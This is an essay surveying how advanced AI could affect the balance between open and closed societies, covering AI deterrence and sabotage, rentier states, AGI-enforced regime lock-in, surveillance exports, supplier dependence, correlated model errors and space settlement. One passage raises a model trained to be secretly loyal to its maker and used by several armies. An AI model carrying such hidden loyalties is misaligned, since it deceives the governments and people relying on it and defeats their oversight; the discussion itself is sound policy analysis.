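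*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how AI might undermine nuclear deterrence. It could locate hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defences good enough to block retaliation. The paper calls the resulting position a "strategic monopoly" and distinguishes it from a lesser dominance that leaves nuclear deterrence intact. Only a strategic monopoly would amount to complete world domination, but lesser dominance could still be enough to control countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector.

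Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that rivals would wait while one state pulled ahead. A state that races to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, may lose control of it and endanger everyone. If the state keeps control, it threatens its rivals' survival. Either way, its rivals have a reason to sabotage the project, for example by quietly hacking a training run or bombing a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues call this deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and believe that the AI superpowers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let outsiders see some of what happens inside them.

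For such threats to work, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), states need clear red lines, a way to detect when a rival crosses them, and the ability and will to respond. Security at AI projects must keep the technology from terrorists while still allowing rival governments to watch and damage the projects. Rivals may also get no warning if a little extra training can turn an existing model into a dangerous one.

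Economic growth makes a particularly poor red line because a country that outgrows the others through trade and investment may never do any single thing that would justify an attack. Rivals who expect to fall behind may therefore be tempted to strike while they still can. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

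Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also list preventive war among the dangers of an AI race, and they question whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. They dispute the argument, made by advocates of racing, that countries face a prisoner's dilemma in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. In their view, this argument leaves out how much racing adds to the risk of catastrophe for both countries, and that one country's restraint can make the other less likely to race.

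If sabotage worked, the world would still have several great powers, but none of them would be more open as a result. A dictatorship could use it to hold back a democracy as easily as the reverse.

### What middle powers can do

Most countries can neither lead in AI nor credibly threaten to sabotage those that do, but some control things the leaders need. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC, and Japan makes much of the equipment in chip factories. In return for supplying these, they could demand access to the best models or a guaranteed share of chips. They would have to bargain early, since a leader with much better AI might learn to make the same machines itself. They would also get better terms by bargaining together, because a leader can play separate suppliers off against each other.

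Other countries are trying to attract data centres. The Council of Economic Advisers describes a partnership between the United Arab Emirates and American companies including OpenAI and Nvidia, and a new Saudi AI company with a $10 billion venture fund. A host government can tax a data centre or switch off its power, but it may still need foreign chips and software to run it. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties within and between countries. This would make it harder for any one country, including one that had just had a coup, to cut everyone else off.

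Middle powers can also join a leader's bloc. The United States has formed Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains whose members include Japan and Qatar. Members may get better access to chips and models, but they come to depend on the same supplier. If the United States became a closed society, its partners could lose their chips, their AI services and their military protector at the same time, which would be a common-cause failure. A partner could protect itself by also using Chinese open models and selling to both sides. But a bloc that hoped to outgrow China would have to forbid much of that trade.

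## Would AI weaken exit and outside pressure even if many states survived?

Even if no country outgrew the rest, the world's 195 or so governments could lose much of their power to correct one another. Emigration, revolt and the death of rulers have put pressure on closed governments because those governments need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and, eventually, heirs. AI that can do people's work could remove these needs inside each state, even if the number of states stayed the same.

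### When a ruler can spare the people who leave

East Germany built the Berlin Wall because it could not do without the workers it was losing. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments' need for their citizens may do more than elections to make them act as people want. States have needed labour, taxes and military service from their citizens, and have often extended schooling and political rights in return. Even the dictators of South Korea and Taiwan had to educate their workers, which the paper counts among the reasons both countries later became democracies. If AI systems did most of the work and governments taxed the profits, rulers would lose this reason to treat people well, even if nobody had planned it.

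If a nurse pays $12,000 a year in tax and receives $9,000 in state services, her government loses $3,000 a year when she emigrates. If AI and robots took over her job and she paid only $2,000 in tax on what she buys, her government would instead save $7,000 a year when she left. In Clark, Golder and Golder's game, a government gives in to a protester only if it would lose more from her departure than from giving in, so it would ignore the nurse. It would also have no financial reason to stop her from leaving. AI might therefore make closed countries easier to leave while making each departure less useful to those who stay.

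Some governments already get income that hardly depends on their people's work. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare a future AI economy to states that live on oil or minerals. Such states often neglect their citizens because educating them brings in no extra revenue. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

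Oil states differ greatly in how they treat people, though. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, 159 of every thousand children born in 1971 died young, but only 9 of those born in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the figure fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute such differences to the threat of revolt, which led rulers who feared their people to placate them with welfare states. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect anyone from a government with advanced AI, which could detect a revolt early and put it down with drones. It could also withdraw its concessions once the danger had passed.

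The evidence on oil is disputed. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own past over more than a century and found that relying on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Drago and Laine themselves cite a study in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy before it found oil, and its people share the proceeds. If AI income works the same way, it will do the most harm where people already have little say, and emigration will put the least pressure on the countries that most need it.

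These forecasts also assume that AI can eventually replace people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar one, points out that such accounts take uninterrupted AI progress for granted. In the United States, workers' share of national income has stayed near 60% for over a century despite repeated waves of automation. If power stations still needed a few thousand engineers, those engineers could do more damage by striking or emigrating than most workers can today. But a dictator could afford to pay them very well, so their leverage might not help anyone else.

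Having many states could speed up the change. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments that rely on people for defence and administration to fall behind those that hand more of this work to AI. Drago and Laine add that a state that taxes its AI companies to support people without jobs might lose ground to one that doesn't. Competition between states, which is supposed to punish governments for mistreating people, would then reward them for no longer needing people. It would affect every state at once, so within the same decade a hundred governments could lose their incentive to treat people well. A treaty might slow this down, but each government would have to trust its rivals to keep to it.

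### Whether another country would take them

People who can leave a country still need another one to admit them. Drago and Laine expect AI to reduce the chances to migrate, because they think governments admit immigrants mainly for the economic benefit of their work. The Gulf monarchies are an extreme example. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, but most are there on work permits and very few ever become citizens. If robots could build towers and clean hotels, these governments would have little reason to issue the permits.

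In a country that lived on shared AI profits, newcomers would also claim a share. Norway's oil fund holds over $300,000 for each resident. If the population grew by a tenth and everyone had an equal claim, each share would shrink by about $27,000. Voters who now worry that immigrants will take their jobs might instead worry that immigrants will reduce their dividends.

But countries have never admitted refugees only for their labour. The United States welcomed Cubans during the Cold War partly because their flight embarrassed Castro. Hosting refugees would also become easier to afford. If AI made a country ten times richer and the cost of housing a refugee stayed the same, that cost would be a tenth as large a share of the country's income. Finding refuge would then depend mostly on how generous voters felt. Having many open countries would help, because a persecuted family needs only one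 to admit them. If each of fifty countries had a 5% chance of admitting the family and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would is 92%.

### Regimes that need no heirs or soldiers

Caplan thought a totalitarian regime was weakest when its ruler died, because the heirs might no longer believe in it. Such a regime is also weak whenever it has to order people to shoot their neighbours. On 9 October 1989, security forces gathered in Leipzig to break up the Monday demonstration, but pulled back when about 70,000 people turned out. Replacing soldiers and police with machines built to obey would remove two restraints on government that Kulveit and colleagues describe. As a group, soldiers and police can overthrow a government or let others do so, and as individuals they can refuse an order.

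Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explained how AI could also solve the problem of succession in their report *AGI and Lock-in*. MacAskill summarises their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose that a government wants its constitution to last for ever. It could

1. train an AGI to understand the constitution and make enforcing it the AGI's goal;
2. build all police and military robots to obey the constitution, prevent anyone from building disloyal ones, and defer to the AGI in disputes;
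3. keep copies of the AGI in several places, so that nobody could destroy them all;
4. reload the original from time to time to check that the AIs now in service haven't drifted from their goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to say what the American constitution means. Gorbachev's predecessors could no longer check what he did with the system he inherited, but under this scheme the founders' understanding of the constitution would survive after they had all died.

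MacAskill points out that a single country could adopt the scheme without a world government, and that the result could last indefinitely if the country kept a stable share of world power. He describes two other ways a regime could avoid losing its heirs' loyalty. Medicine or digital copying might let rulers live indefinitely, and a Stalin who could be copied might fill the Politburo and the army with versions of himself. Or a regime might design its future citizens, human or digital, to agree with it, so that it would not need to spy on them and they would not want to leave.

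A regime might reach this position gradually. MacAskill imagines leaders who secure their power for ten years, use that time to secure it for another twenty, then another forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in the first ten years, and that this chance halves in each period that follows. They would have about an 82% chance of still being in power after six periods, or 630 years. If they instead faced a 10% risk every decade, that chance would be about one in 760.

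Such leaders would face several obstacles. They would have to specify what they want precisely enough for an AI to apply it to situations nobody had foreseen, and any mistakes would be permanent too. They would also need human engineers and officers to build the system, who would have a strong reason to act before it replaced them, or to make it loyal to themselves. Some dictators might not want a constitution that also binds them. MacAskill isn't confident that leaders will make their aims permanent in this way, but thinks it likely enough this century to deserve attention.

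Open societies could use the same methods. An AI that guarded free elections and a free press would be very hard for an ambitious president to corrupt. But it would also have to protect people's ability to change everything else, including laws that its designers were sure were right. Such a goal might be harder to write than one that keeps a ruler in power.

If open and closed societies could both make themselves permanent, the restoration claim would fail, because outsiders could no longer reopen a closed society. The number of societies would still matter for the survival claim, because with more of them it would be more likely that at least one made its openness permanent. But this holds only if the societies are independent, and sharing AI suppliers makes them less so.

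### How China bought facial recognition and sold it abroad

The best evidence that AI already helps closed governments stay closed comes from facial recognition in China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of local unrest since the early 2010s with contracts in which police and other security agencies bought the technology. They found that after unrest, agencies bought more facial recognition and more high-resolution cameras. The agencies then hired fewer police officers and moved more of the force into skilled desk jobs.

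It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced protest, because the places that bought the most also had the most unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather that makes protests more likely everywhere, for reasons unrelated to what the police own. That weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition for security agencies. Buying AI for other government purposes made no such difference, which suggests that the surveillance was responsible.

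Repression also helped the industry. Within two years of winning their first contract from a security agency in an area with unrest, companies were producing about 49% more software, including products for ordinary customers, and were about three times as likely to start exporting. In this industry, government spending on controlling people funded invention, even though closed societies are expected to stifle invention and fall behind. Beraja and colleagues caution that they don't claim China's stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry grew mainly out of repression.

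In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021 in which firms from 36 countries sold surveillance AI to buyers in 136. Chinese firms made 250 of the sales and American firms 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China, and more so in years of unrest, though they didn't buy more of China's other advanced technology in those years. American exports showed no such political bias.

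In autocracies and weak democracies, the purchases coincided with a decline in political institutions. Beraja and colleagues can't show that the technology caused the decline, since a government that is cracking down may buy cameras and jail editors in the same year. They found no erosion of elections in mature democracies that bought Chinese systems. Their data come largely from company announcements and press reports, which probably miss secret deals. Still, their study provides the most direct evidence that closed societies use trade to help others close, an influence represented by d in the reopening model.

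These data all concern facial recognition, but a secret police force also has to read letters and listen to calls, which used to take many people. By 1989, East Germany's Ministry for State Security had about 91,000 employees and well over 150,000 informants for a population of 16 million. Language models can do much of this work, and can follow exiles as well. In February 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts whose users were developing and promoting a social media monitoring tool. The users claimed that it sent reports on protests in Western countries to the Chinese authorities, though OpenAI could not confirm this.

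Democracies buy similar systems. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems, including licence-plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain, the platform Chinese police use in Xinjiang, and Russia's Sfera. They found that systems in democracies and autocracies shared features that enable authoritarian practices, though they had expected these features to differ greatly between regimes. The shared features included police access to data that other agencies had collected, and staff who ignored the rules on human oversight. They also found that when many agencies and companies share a system, it can be hard to hold any of them responsible.

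Sania and colleagues chose their six cases partly because the systems were well documented, so the comparison doesn't show how common such features are or how much harm they do. It also treats systems of very different scale and purpose as comparable. Whether a society is open still matters, as one of the six cases shows. Amsterdam built a tool called Slimme Check to select welfare applications for investigation, and dropped it after a pilot showed that it was still biased. In Xinjiang, nobody could have got the police platform withdrawn by publishing its error rates.

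### Many governments and few suppliers

A government that runs on AI may depend on a few foreign companies. According to researchers at Oxford University, only 32 countries had specialised AI data centres in 2025, and American and Chinese companies operated more than 90% of those that other organisations could rent.

Governments have already seen the risks of such dependence. In March 2025 the United States briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine and suspended its access to some commercial satellite images. That spring the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had cut off the court, which later decided to switch to German open-source software. Suppliers can also fail by accident. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia interrupted services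 around the world, including those of British banks and the British tax authority.

The political scientist Allison Stanger (2026) argues in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* that a few companies are acquiring governmental power over their users, who have "no exit and no voice". The same company trains a model, operates the computers the model runs on, and decides who may use it and how. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its most capable model to only about 50 selected partners. In June, President Trump signed an order for a voluntary scheme under which AI companies give the American government up to 30 days' early access to their most advanced models. Stanger writes mainly about Americans, who can at least vote for the government that runs the scheme, whereas a ministry in Nairobi or Lisbon that relies on the same models has even less say.

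A supplier whose own country had closed could use its AI to spy on foreign customers as well as cut them off. A company or government might also train a model to be secretly loyal to it. If several armies then used that model, their separate commands would offer little protection. In the common-cause formula, these risks raise c, the chance of a shock that closes every polity together.

Shared models could also make societies think alike while they are still open. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg tested more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each had picked at random from the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. The most accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had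 built them, so a government can't get a fully independent opinion just by consulting a second company's model.

Open-ended questions give similar results. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, and most answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". Governments also ask models for advice on subjects such as pensions or groundwater, where mistakes can do harm. If fifty governments followed the same mistaken advice, none of them would have a neighbour whose better results could reveal the mistake.

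Some of this similarity is less worrying than it looks. Two models may give the same wrong answer because it is plausible, or because the answer key is wrong, and human experts from different countries often share errors too. Officials also don't have to take a model's advice. But fifty finance ministries with their own economists probably differ more from one another than fifty that all consult the same three models.

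### How AI could help small states and critics

Open models reduce the danger of a supplier cutting off its customers, because nobody can recall a file that a country has already downloaded. They also need less and less special equipment. Stanger describes a laptop chip, announced in May 2026, that can run a model with 120 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. But she warns that an AI on someone's own machine may still follow permissions that its maker wrote and can change. A downloaded model can also carry its maker's errors and biases into every country that uses it.

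Countries can also train their own models. In September 2025 universities in Switzerland, a country of nine million people, released Apertus, an open model trained on more than a thousand languages, and published its training data and methods. However, the supercomputer that trained Apertus uses Nvidia chips, so the Swiss still depend on the chip supply chain even though they gained independence from AI companies.

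AI could make small polities cheaper to run. A tax authority that needs 100 specialists employs one in every 500 people in a country of 50,000, but only one in every 500,000 in a country of 50 million. If AI did most of the specialists' work, more small communities could afford to govern themselves. But AI might also tie them more closely to the company that supplies it. In 2025 Albania's prime minister named Diella, an AI system the government had developed with Microsoft, as minister for public procurement, hoping to reduce corruption.

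Machine translation makes it easier for people to compare societies and to leave their own. Someone who reads only Burmese can now follow a debate in the Danish parliament, and a refugee can talk to a landlord or a doctor before learning the language. But translation can't help people read pages their government blocks.

AI can also give critics some protection. After Venezuela's disputed election in 2024, when the government was arresting journalists, a group of news organisations had two computer-generated presenters read their reports so that no reporter had to appear on screen. In Belarus the same year, exiled opposition figures put forward an AI "candidate" for parliament that the police could not arrest. Neither effort removed its country's government, but both let people criticise it at less risk.

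In societies that are still open, AI and related tools could make voice more effective. Stanger describes how Taiwan dealt with a surge in investment scams that used faked videos in 2024. The government invited 447 citizens, chosen to represent the population, to discuss the problem online. Support for forcing platforms to reveal how their algorithms work fell by 27.5 points after people considered the drawbacks, while nearly nine in ten backed making platforms detect and label AI-generated content. Within months, parliament passed a law against online fraud that reflected some of the citizens' concerns, but they had this influence only because the government had chosen to consult them.

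A closed government also controls the networks critics depend on. In September 2025 the Taliban shut down the internet across Afghanistan for about two days. An open model on a laptop would have kept working, but its owner could not have used it to reach anyone else.

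## Would settlements in space add independent societies or fix the first mover's lead?

The Taliban could cut off Afghanistan's communications because the cables and masts were within their reach. A government on Earth would find it much harder to silence or occupy a settlement on another planet. People who hope that settlements in space will add independent societies rely mainly on this distance.

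A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits. That delay prevents live conversation, but a government on Earth could still govern a settlement there. Britain had governed American colonies for over 150 years when they declared independence in 1776, and news of the declaration took more than a month to reach London. Sending troops to Mars would take much longer than sending orders. With present rockets the trip takes six to nine months, and the planets line up for it only once every 26 months, so a government that had just missed a launch window would need almost three years to land troops.

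Central control becomes nearly impossible beyond the solar system. The nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is 4.2 light years away, so settlers there would wait more than eight years for an answer from Earth. A message from one edge of the Milky Way to the other would take about 100,000 years. A ruler could send loyal officials or obedient AIs with the settlers, but could do little if those officials or AIs stopped obeying. Space also has room for new societies. Unlike the founders of Próspera, settlers on Mars would have no neighbours who feared for their land.

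A self-sufficient settlement on Mars might also escape a shock that closed every society on Earth, but one that imported its medicines and spare parts would fail soon after its suppliers did.

### Who controls the air

Charles Cockell, an astrobiologist at the University of Edinburgh, argues in *Extraterrestrial Liberty* (2013) that a settlement in space could become a tyranny mainly because someone has to manufacture the air. A person needs about 0.8 kg of oxygen a day, and whoever runs the plant that makes it can threaten everyone else. The same is true of water and heat. One broken seal could kill everyone in the settlement, so its rulers would have a plausible excuse to watch everybody and treat disobedience as sabotage. Critics couldn't just leave, because nobody can survive outside without a spacesuit and the next ship home might be two years away.

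A settlement could therefore be independent of Earth but closed from the day it was founded. Cockell's remedy, which he calls freedom engineering, is to design settlements so that no single group controls what people need to live, for example by having several separate producers make the oxygen. But ten small oxygen plants would probably need more resources than one large one, and the first settlers will be short of everything. However, a settlement of 200 people with one reactor engineer would depend on her, so its rulers would have to listen when she complained, at least until a robot could replace her.

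The political scientist Daniel Deudney opposes settling space for the foreseeable future. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he argues that independent worlds would probably fight each other, especially once their inhabitants had diverged biologically, and that people who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. He also fears that a state could rule everyone on Earth by dominating the space around it. He wants people to use space to solve problems on Earth instead.

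Millidge (2017), in *Some Thoughts On Space War And Space Strategy*, takes a similar view of war within the solar system. He calls planets a "deathtrap" because they follow known orbits and can't dodge. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was only 10 km across, and he thinks an independent spacefaring polity could easily send another like it at Earth. It probably wouldn't be easy, since moving such a mass would take years and astronomers might notice. But governments that took the danger seriously would have a strong reason never to let a settlement become independent.

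### What the Outer Space Treaty allows

Present law also makes independence difficult. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, Russia and China have all joined, the country that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it and its crew, including on other planets. Governments must also authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. A Mars base that an American company built and registered in the United States would therefore be under American jurisdiction, much like an American ship at sea. In 2020 SpaceX wrote in the terms of service for Starlink, its internet business, that Mars was a "free planet" over which no government on Earth had authority, but a contract with customers can't exempt a company from the treaty. The treaty has no procedure by which settlers could become independent.

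The Outer Space Treaty's main protection against a first mover is its ban on "national appropriation", so no country can claim the Moon or any other part of space as its territory. Governments disagree about whether someone may still own what they dig up. A 2015 American law allows American companies to do so. The Artemis Accords, a set of principles that dozens of countries have signed, though not China or Russia, also allow such ownership. The Accords provide for "safety zones" around a country's operations, which could in practice keep others away from the best sites, such as ice deposits near the Moon's south pole.

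The Outer Space Treaty sets no limit on how much sunlight anyone may collect. It bans nuclear weapons in orbit but allows conventional ones there, and a country can withdraw on one year's notice. The treaty therefore gives little protection against a country that is able to take most of the solar system and willing to break with other countries.

### Turning a temporary lead into a permanent one

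Davidson doubted that a leader in AI could outgrow the world mainly because other countries would copy its technology. In the same Forethought essay, he describes how the leader might stay ahead even then, by claiming solar energy in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, and nobody has claimed the rest.

Suppose two countries have equal land and equal populations, but one produces 90% of their combined output because its technology is better. If the other eventually copies all of that technology, each will produce half. But if they divide the Sun's energy in proportion to their output while the leader is still ahead, the leader will get 90% of it, and the Sun provides almost all the energy there is. The follower can still copy the leader's technology but will have only a ninth as much energy to use it with.

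Davidson leaves open whether the leading country could take more than its proportional share. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, especially if other countries understood what was at stake. But he finds it plausible that whoever moves first could take nearly everything.

Jordan Stone, who writes about the governance of space, has suggested how that could happen. He divides the competition for the long-term future into three stages, over the resources of the Earth, the Sun and the galaxy. He guesses that the first has about a 70% chance of being decisive, the second about 30%, and the third almost none. The second stage is a competition to build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Machines could build the collectors from asteroids and use their power to mine more asteroids. Stone calculates that a swarm begun with $500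 million of equipment could be 80 times larger after four years, so a rival who started then would need $40 billion to match it. Collectors closer to the Sun would also shade those behind them, so the owner of the most heat-resistant design might block everyone else's light.

These figures depend on self-copying factories that nobody has built, and on a rival doing nothing for four years. A country that could build such factories in space could also build them on Earth, where others would see them. Stone thinks the first mover might disguise its swarm as an asteroid mine, but gives this only about a 20% chance of working, and even then only briefly.

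### America's lead in rockets

In a November 2026 conversation in Forethought's *ForeWord*, Davidson and Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, talked about the first step in such a race, getting equipment off the Earth. They discussed why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. Elon Musk has made a similar claim about SpaceX, which he runs, according to Geekspin's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will carry 99% of Earth’s cargo to space*.

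The present share is much lower. PitchBook's *SpaceX Initiation Report* (2026) puts SpaceX's share at about 52% of all orbital launches in 2025. The company makes more than five in six American launches, according to *Key Takeaways from “Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market”*, a summary from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. If that ratio held in 2025, the United States made at most about 62% of the world's launches.

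Counting launches understates SpaceX's lead, because its rockets carry more than most. Suppose the company already puts 85 of every 100 tonnes into orbit, or about 2,800 tonnes a year. To reach 99% while everyone else stood still, it would have to lift about 49,000 tonnes a year. That would take about 490 Starship launches carrying 100 tonnes each, more than one a day. The 99% figure is therefore a forecast that depends on Starship working very well and rivals not improving.

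According to the Aerospace Corporation (2026), two American companies, SpaceX and Blue Origin, are spending large sums of private capital on rockets of this class. China is also developing reusable rockets. In December 2025, LandSpace reached orbit with its Zhuque-3, although the booster crashed during its landing attempt.

Parrack and Davidson also discussed whether the United States could use its lead to keep rivals out of space. Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, is meant to include interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles soon after take-off. Such interceptors could also hit rockets carrying satellites. Because each interceptor passes over any one country for only a few minutes, the shield would need a great many of them, and only a country with cheap launches could afford that.

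Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking the interceptors, damaging them with ground-based lasers, or attacking launch sites. SpaceX launches only from Florida, California and Texas. A country with few satellites could also fill low orbits with debris, since it would have less to lose. American officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites. Parrack expects the United States to develop the ability to shut others out but not to use it.

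If it did hold back, it would still have some first-mover advantages. Forethought lists scarce orbital slots, more chances to learn from failures, better space robots, and material mined in space, which doesn't have to be launched from Earth. Once factories in space can use that material to build more factories, growth there no longer depends on rockets. A country that starts with 99 times as much equipment as its rival is between six and seven doublings ahead. If space industry doubles every year, the rival is less than seven years behind. The rival could catch up if there were still unclaimed asteroids and sunlight by then.

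The lead in rockets also belongs to a company more than to a country. The economist Alessio Terzi compares SpaceX to the East India Company, which ruled parts of India for a century before the British government took over (University of Cambridge, 2026). In 2025, when Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's contracts, Musk threatened to retire the Dragon capsule, which would have effectively cut the American government off from the International Space Station. Musk soon backed down. A first settlement on Mars might therefore answer to a company that also controls its air and its only transport home.

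### Whether anyone could conquer a settled star

On Earth, no division of territory has lasted, because someone eventually conquers someone else. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that space could be different because of defence dominance, meaning that territory is much easier to hold than to conquer. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers found ways to overcome them. But if star systems stayed easy to defend even once technology had advanced as far as it could, whoever got them first could keep them permanently.

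The rule for dividing up the stars would then matter enormously. Under "finders keepers", the groups that were strongest when settlement began would stay strongest. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time, and a carefully planned scheme might rest on a moral mistake. Owners could later sell or give away some stars, but MacAskill thinks the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one.

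The first allocation could come early, because expansion needs little energy. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, designed a probe around a 30-gram machine that lands on an asteroid and builds copies of itself. They calculated that about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to start colonising the reachable universe. One version of the probe has a mass of 15 tonnes, nearly all of it for braking by nuclear fusion, and travels at 80% of the speed of light. According to *What are the claims arguments made in Eternity in Six Hours*, a summary of their work, 762 million galaxies are within reach at that speed. Sending one probe to each would take about half an hour of the Sun's output in kinetic energy. The rest of the six hours allows for losses and for spare probes, since some would hit dust on the way.

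Millidge (2026), in *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe*, agrees that this is feasible but warns that new discoveries in physics could greatly change this assessment.

The small amount of energy needed for expansion also helps latecomers. A polity that captured only a thousandth of the Sun's output could collect six hours' worth of the full output in 250 days, so a first mover would have to stop even very small rivals to keep everyone else out of the galaxy. Better engines can make up for a late start. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, a probe travelling at half the speed of light takes 20 million years to reach a galaxy 10 million light years away. One travelling at 80% of the speed of light takes 12.5 million years, so it could leave a million years later and still arrive first.

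In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Millidge considers attacks between galaxies by lasers, projectiles close to the speed of light, and invasion fleets. Lasers can't change course on the way, so they are useful only against targets whose position is predictable millions of years ahead. Fleets have to brake, which means pointing their exhaust at the people they are attacking. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), he says the braking would last thousands of years and be immensely noticeable. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a fleet using fusion to stop from 80% of the speed of light would also need about 450 tonnes at launch for each kilogram that arrives.

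Attackers might get around this by sending a few grams of self-copying machinery to an empty asteroid and building their army there. Defenders would then have to watch every rock in their territory.

Millidge isn't a physicist, and an anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, argues that he gets the spread of laser light wrong by ten orders of magnitude, but accepts that his conclusion may still hold. Light spreads so much over such distances that an attacker would need a mirror a few million kilometres wide to focus an infrared laser on an Earth-sized area in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away.

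A mirror a few kilometres wide would be enough for an attack from the distance of Proxima Centauri. This makes it hard to use Millidge's essay to support MacAskill's argument, which is about star systems, because galaxies may be safe from each other while neighbouring stars are not. Millidge also thought planets within one solar system were almost defenceless. Stone once expected attackers to have the advantage between stars, but later guessed that a defender would need only a fifth of the energy an attacker used. Gwern argues in *Colder Wars* that mutual deterrence will fail in space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost guaranteed. Nobody has evidence that could settle whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage, so a permanent first allocation of stars is only a possibility to plan for.

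### What isolation does to closed societies

If MacAskill is right about defence, open and closed societies around different stars would be safe from each other. That supports the survival claim but weakens the restoration claim. Nobody could invade to remove a dictator, and a refugee travelling at half the speed of light would need more than eight years to reach even the nearest star. A backward tyranny would also have little to fear from its neighbours' progress, so it would escape the dilemma that Caplan thought totalitarian rulers face.

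Comparison between societies would survive best, because broadcasts travel at the speed of light. People around one star could learn that people around another were freer, though the news would be years or centuries old. Their own government could also jam the signal or ban receivers.

In the reopening model, isolation leaves polities with almost no influence on each other. Having many settlements then adds surprisingly little protection. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. Suppose people settled all of them at once, and each settlement stayed open for a century on average before closing permanently. The last one would close after about 2,600 years, compared with 290 years for a world of ten polities.

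The result is very different if closed societies can reopen without outside help. If each did so on average once in a thousand years, about 9% of settlements, or some nine billion, would be open at any time, though people in the other 91 billion could do little except wait for theirs to reopen. Openness could also last if open settlements founded new ones faster than the old ones closed, at least until they ran out of stars. Isolated societies therefore need ways to recover on their own, and AI that locks a regime in place would remove them.

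### When more settlements mean more danger

A galaxy full of independent societies might also destroy itself. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Stone lists disasters that could start in one place and spread everywhere. Someone might release self-copying machines that hunt down civilisations, or an experiment might set off vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Even if each settlement were very unlikely to cause such a disaster, billions of them acting independently for millions of years would almost certainly produce one. Stone, recalling Deudney's argument, suggests that the point of no return could come as early as a self-sustaining colony on Mars, which would drift away from Earth's culture and control.

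The philosopher Toby Ord replied with a simple model. Suppose that in each century every planet has a probability p of destroying its own civilisation and a probability g of destroying everyone's, and that any survivors can resettle the planets that failed. With n planets, the risk of losing everything in a century is roughly

pⁿ + ng

as long as ng is small. This resembles the common-cause formula, except that each new polity adds to the shared risk. If p is 10% and g is one in a million, the risk is about 10% with one planet and 1% with two. It is lowest with six, at seven in a million, and then rises. With a million planets it reaches 63%. Ord chose these numbers only for illustration, but they show that there can be a safest number of settlements and that it may be small.

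The model is about destruction, but it also applies to closure if a single settlement could build machines that conquered all the others. Its result depends heavily on g. If no such disaster is physically possible, g is zero and more planets always help. Stone puts the chance that vacuum decay is possible at 50%. A commenter, Lukas, pointed out that the physicists' survey behind this figure gave much lower odds that anyone could cause it deliberately. He also thought self-copying weapons could be stopped, because an advanced society could detect and destroy them early and defenders could move unpredictably to avoid being hit by a distant attacker. Stone said that "probably" in his title meant just over 50%.

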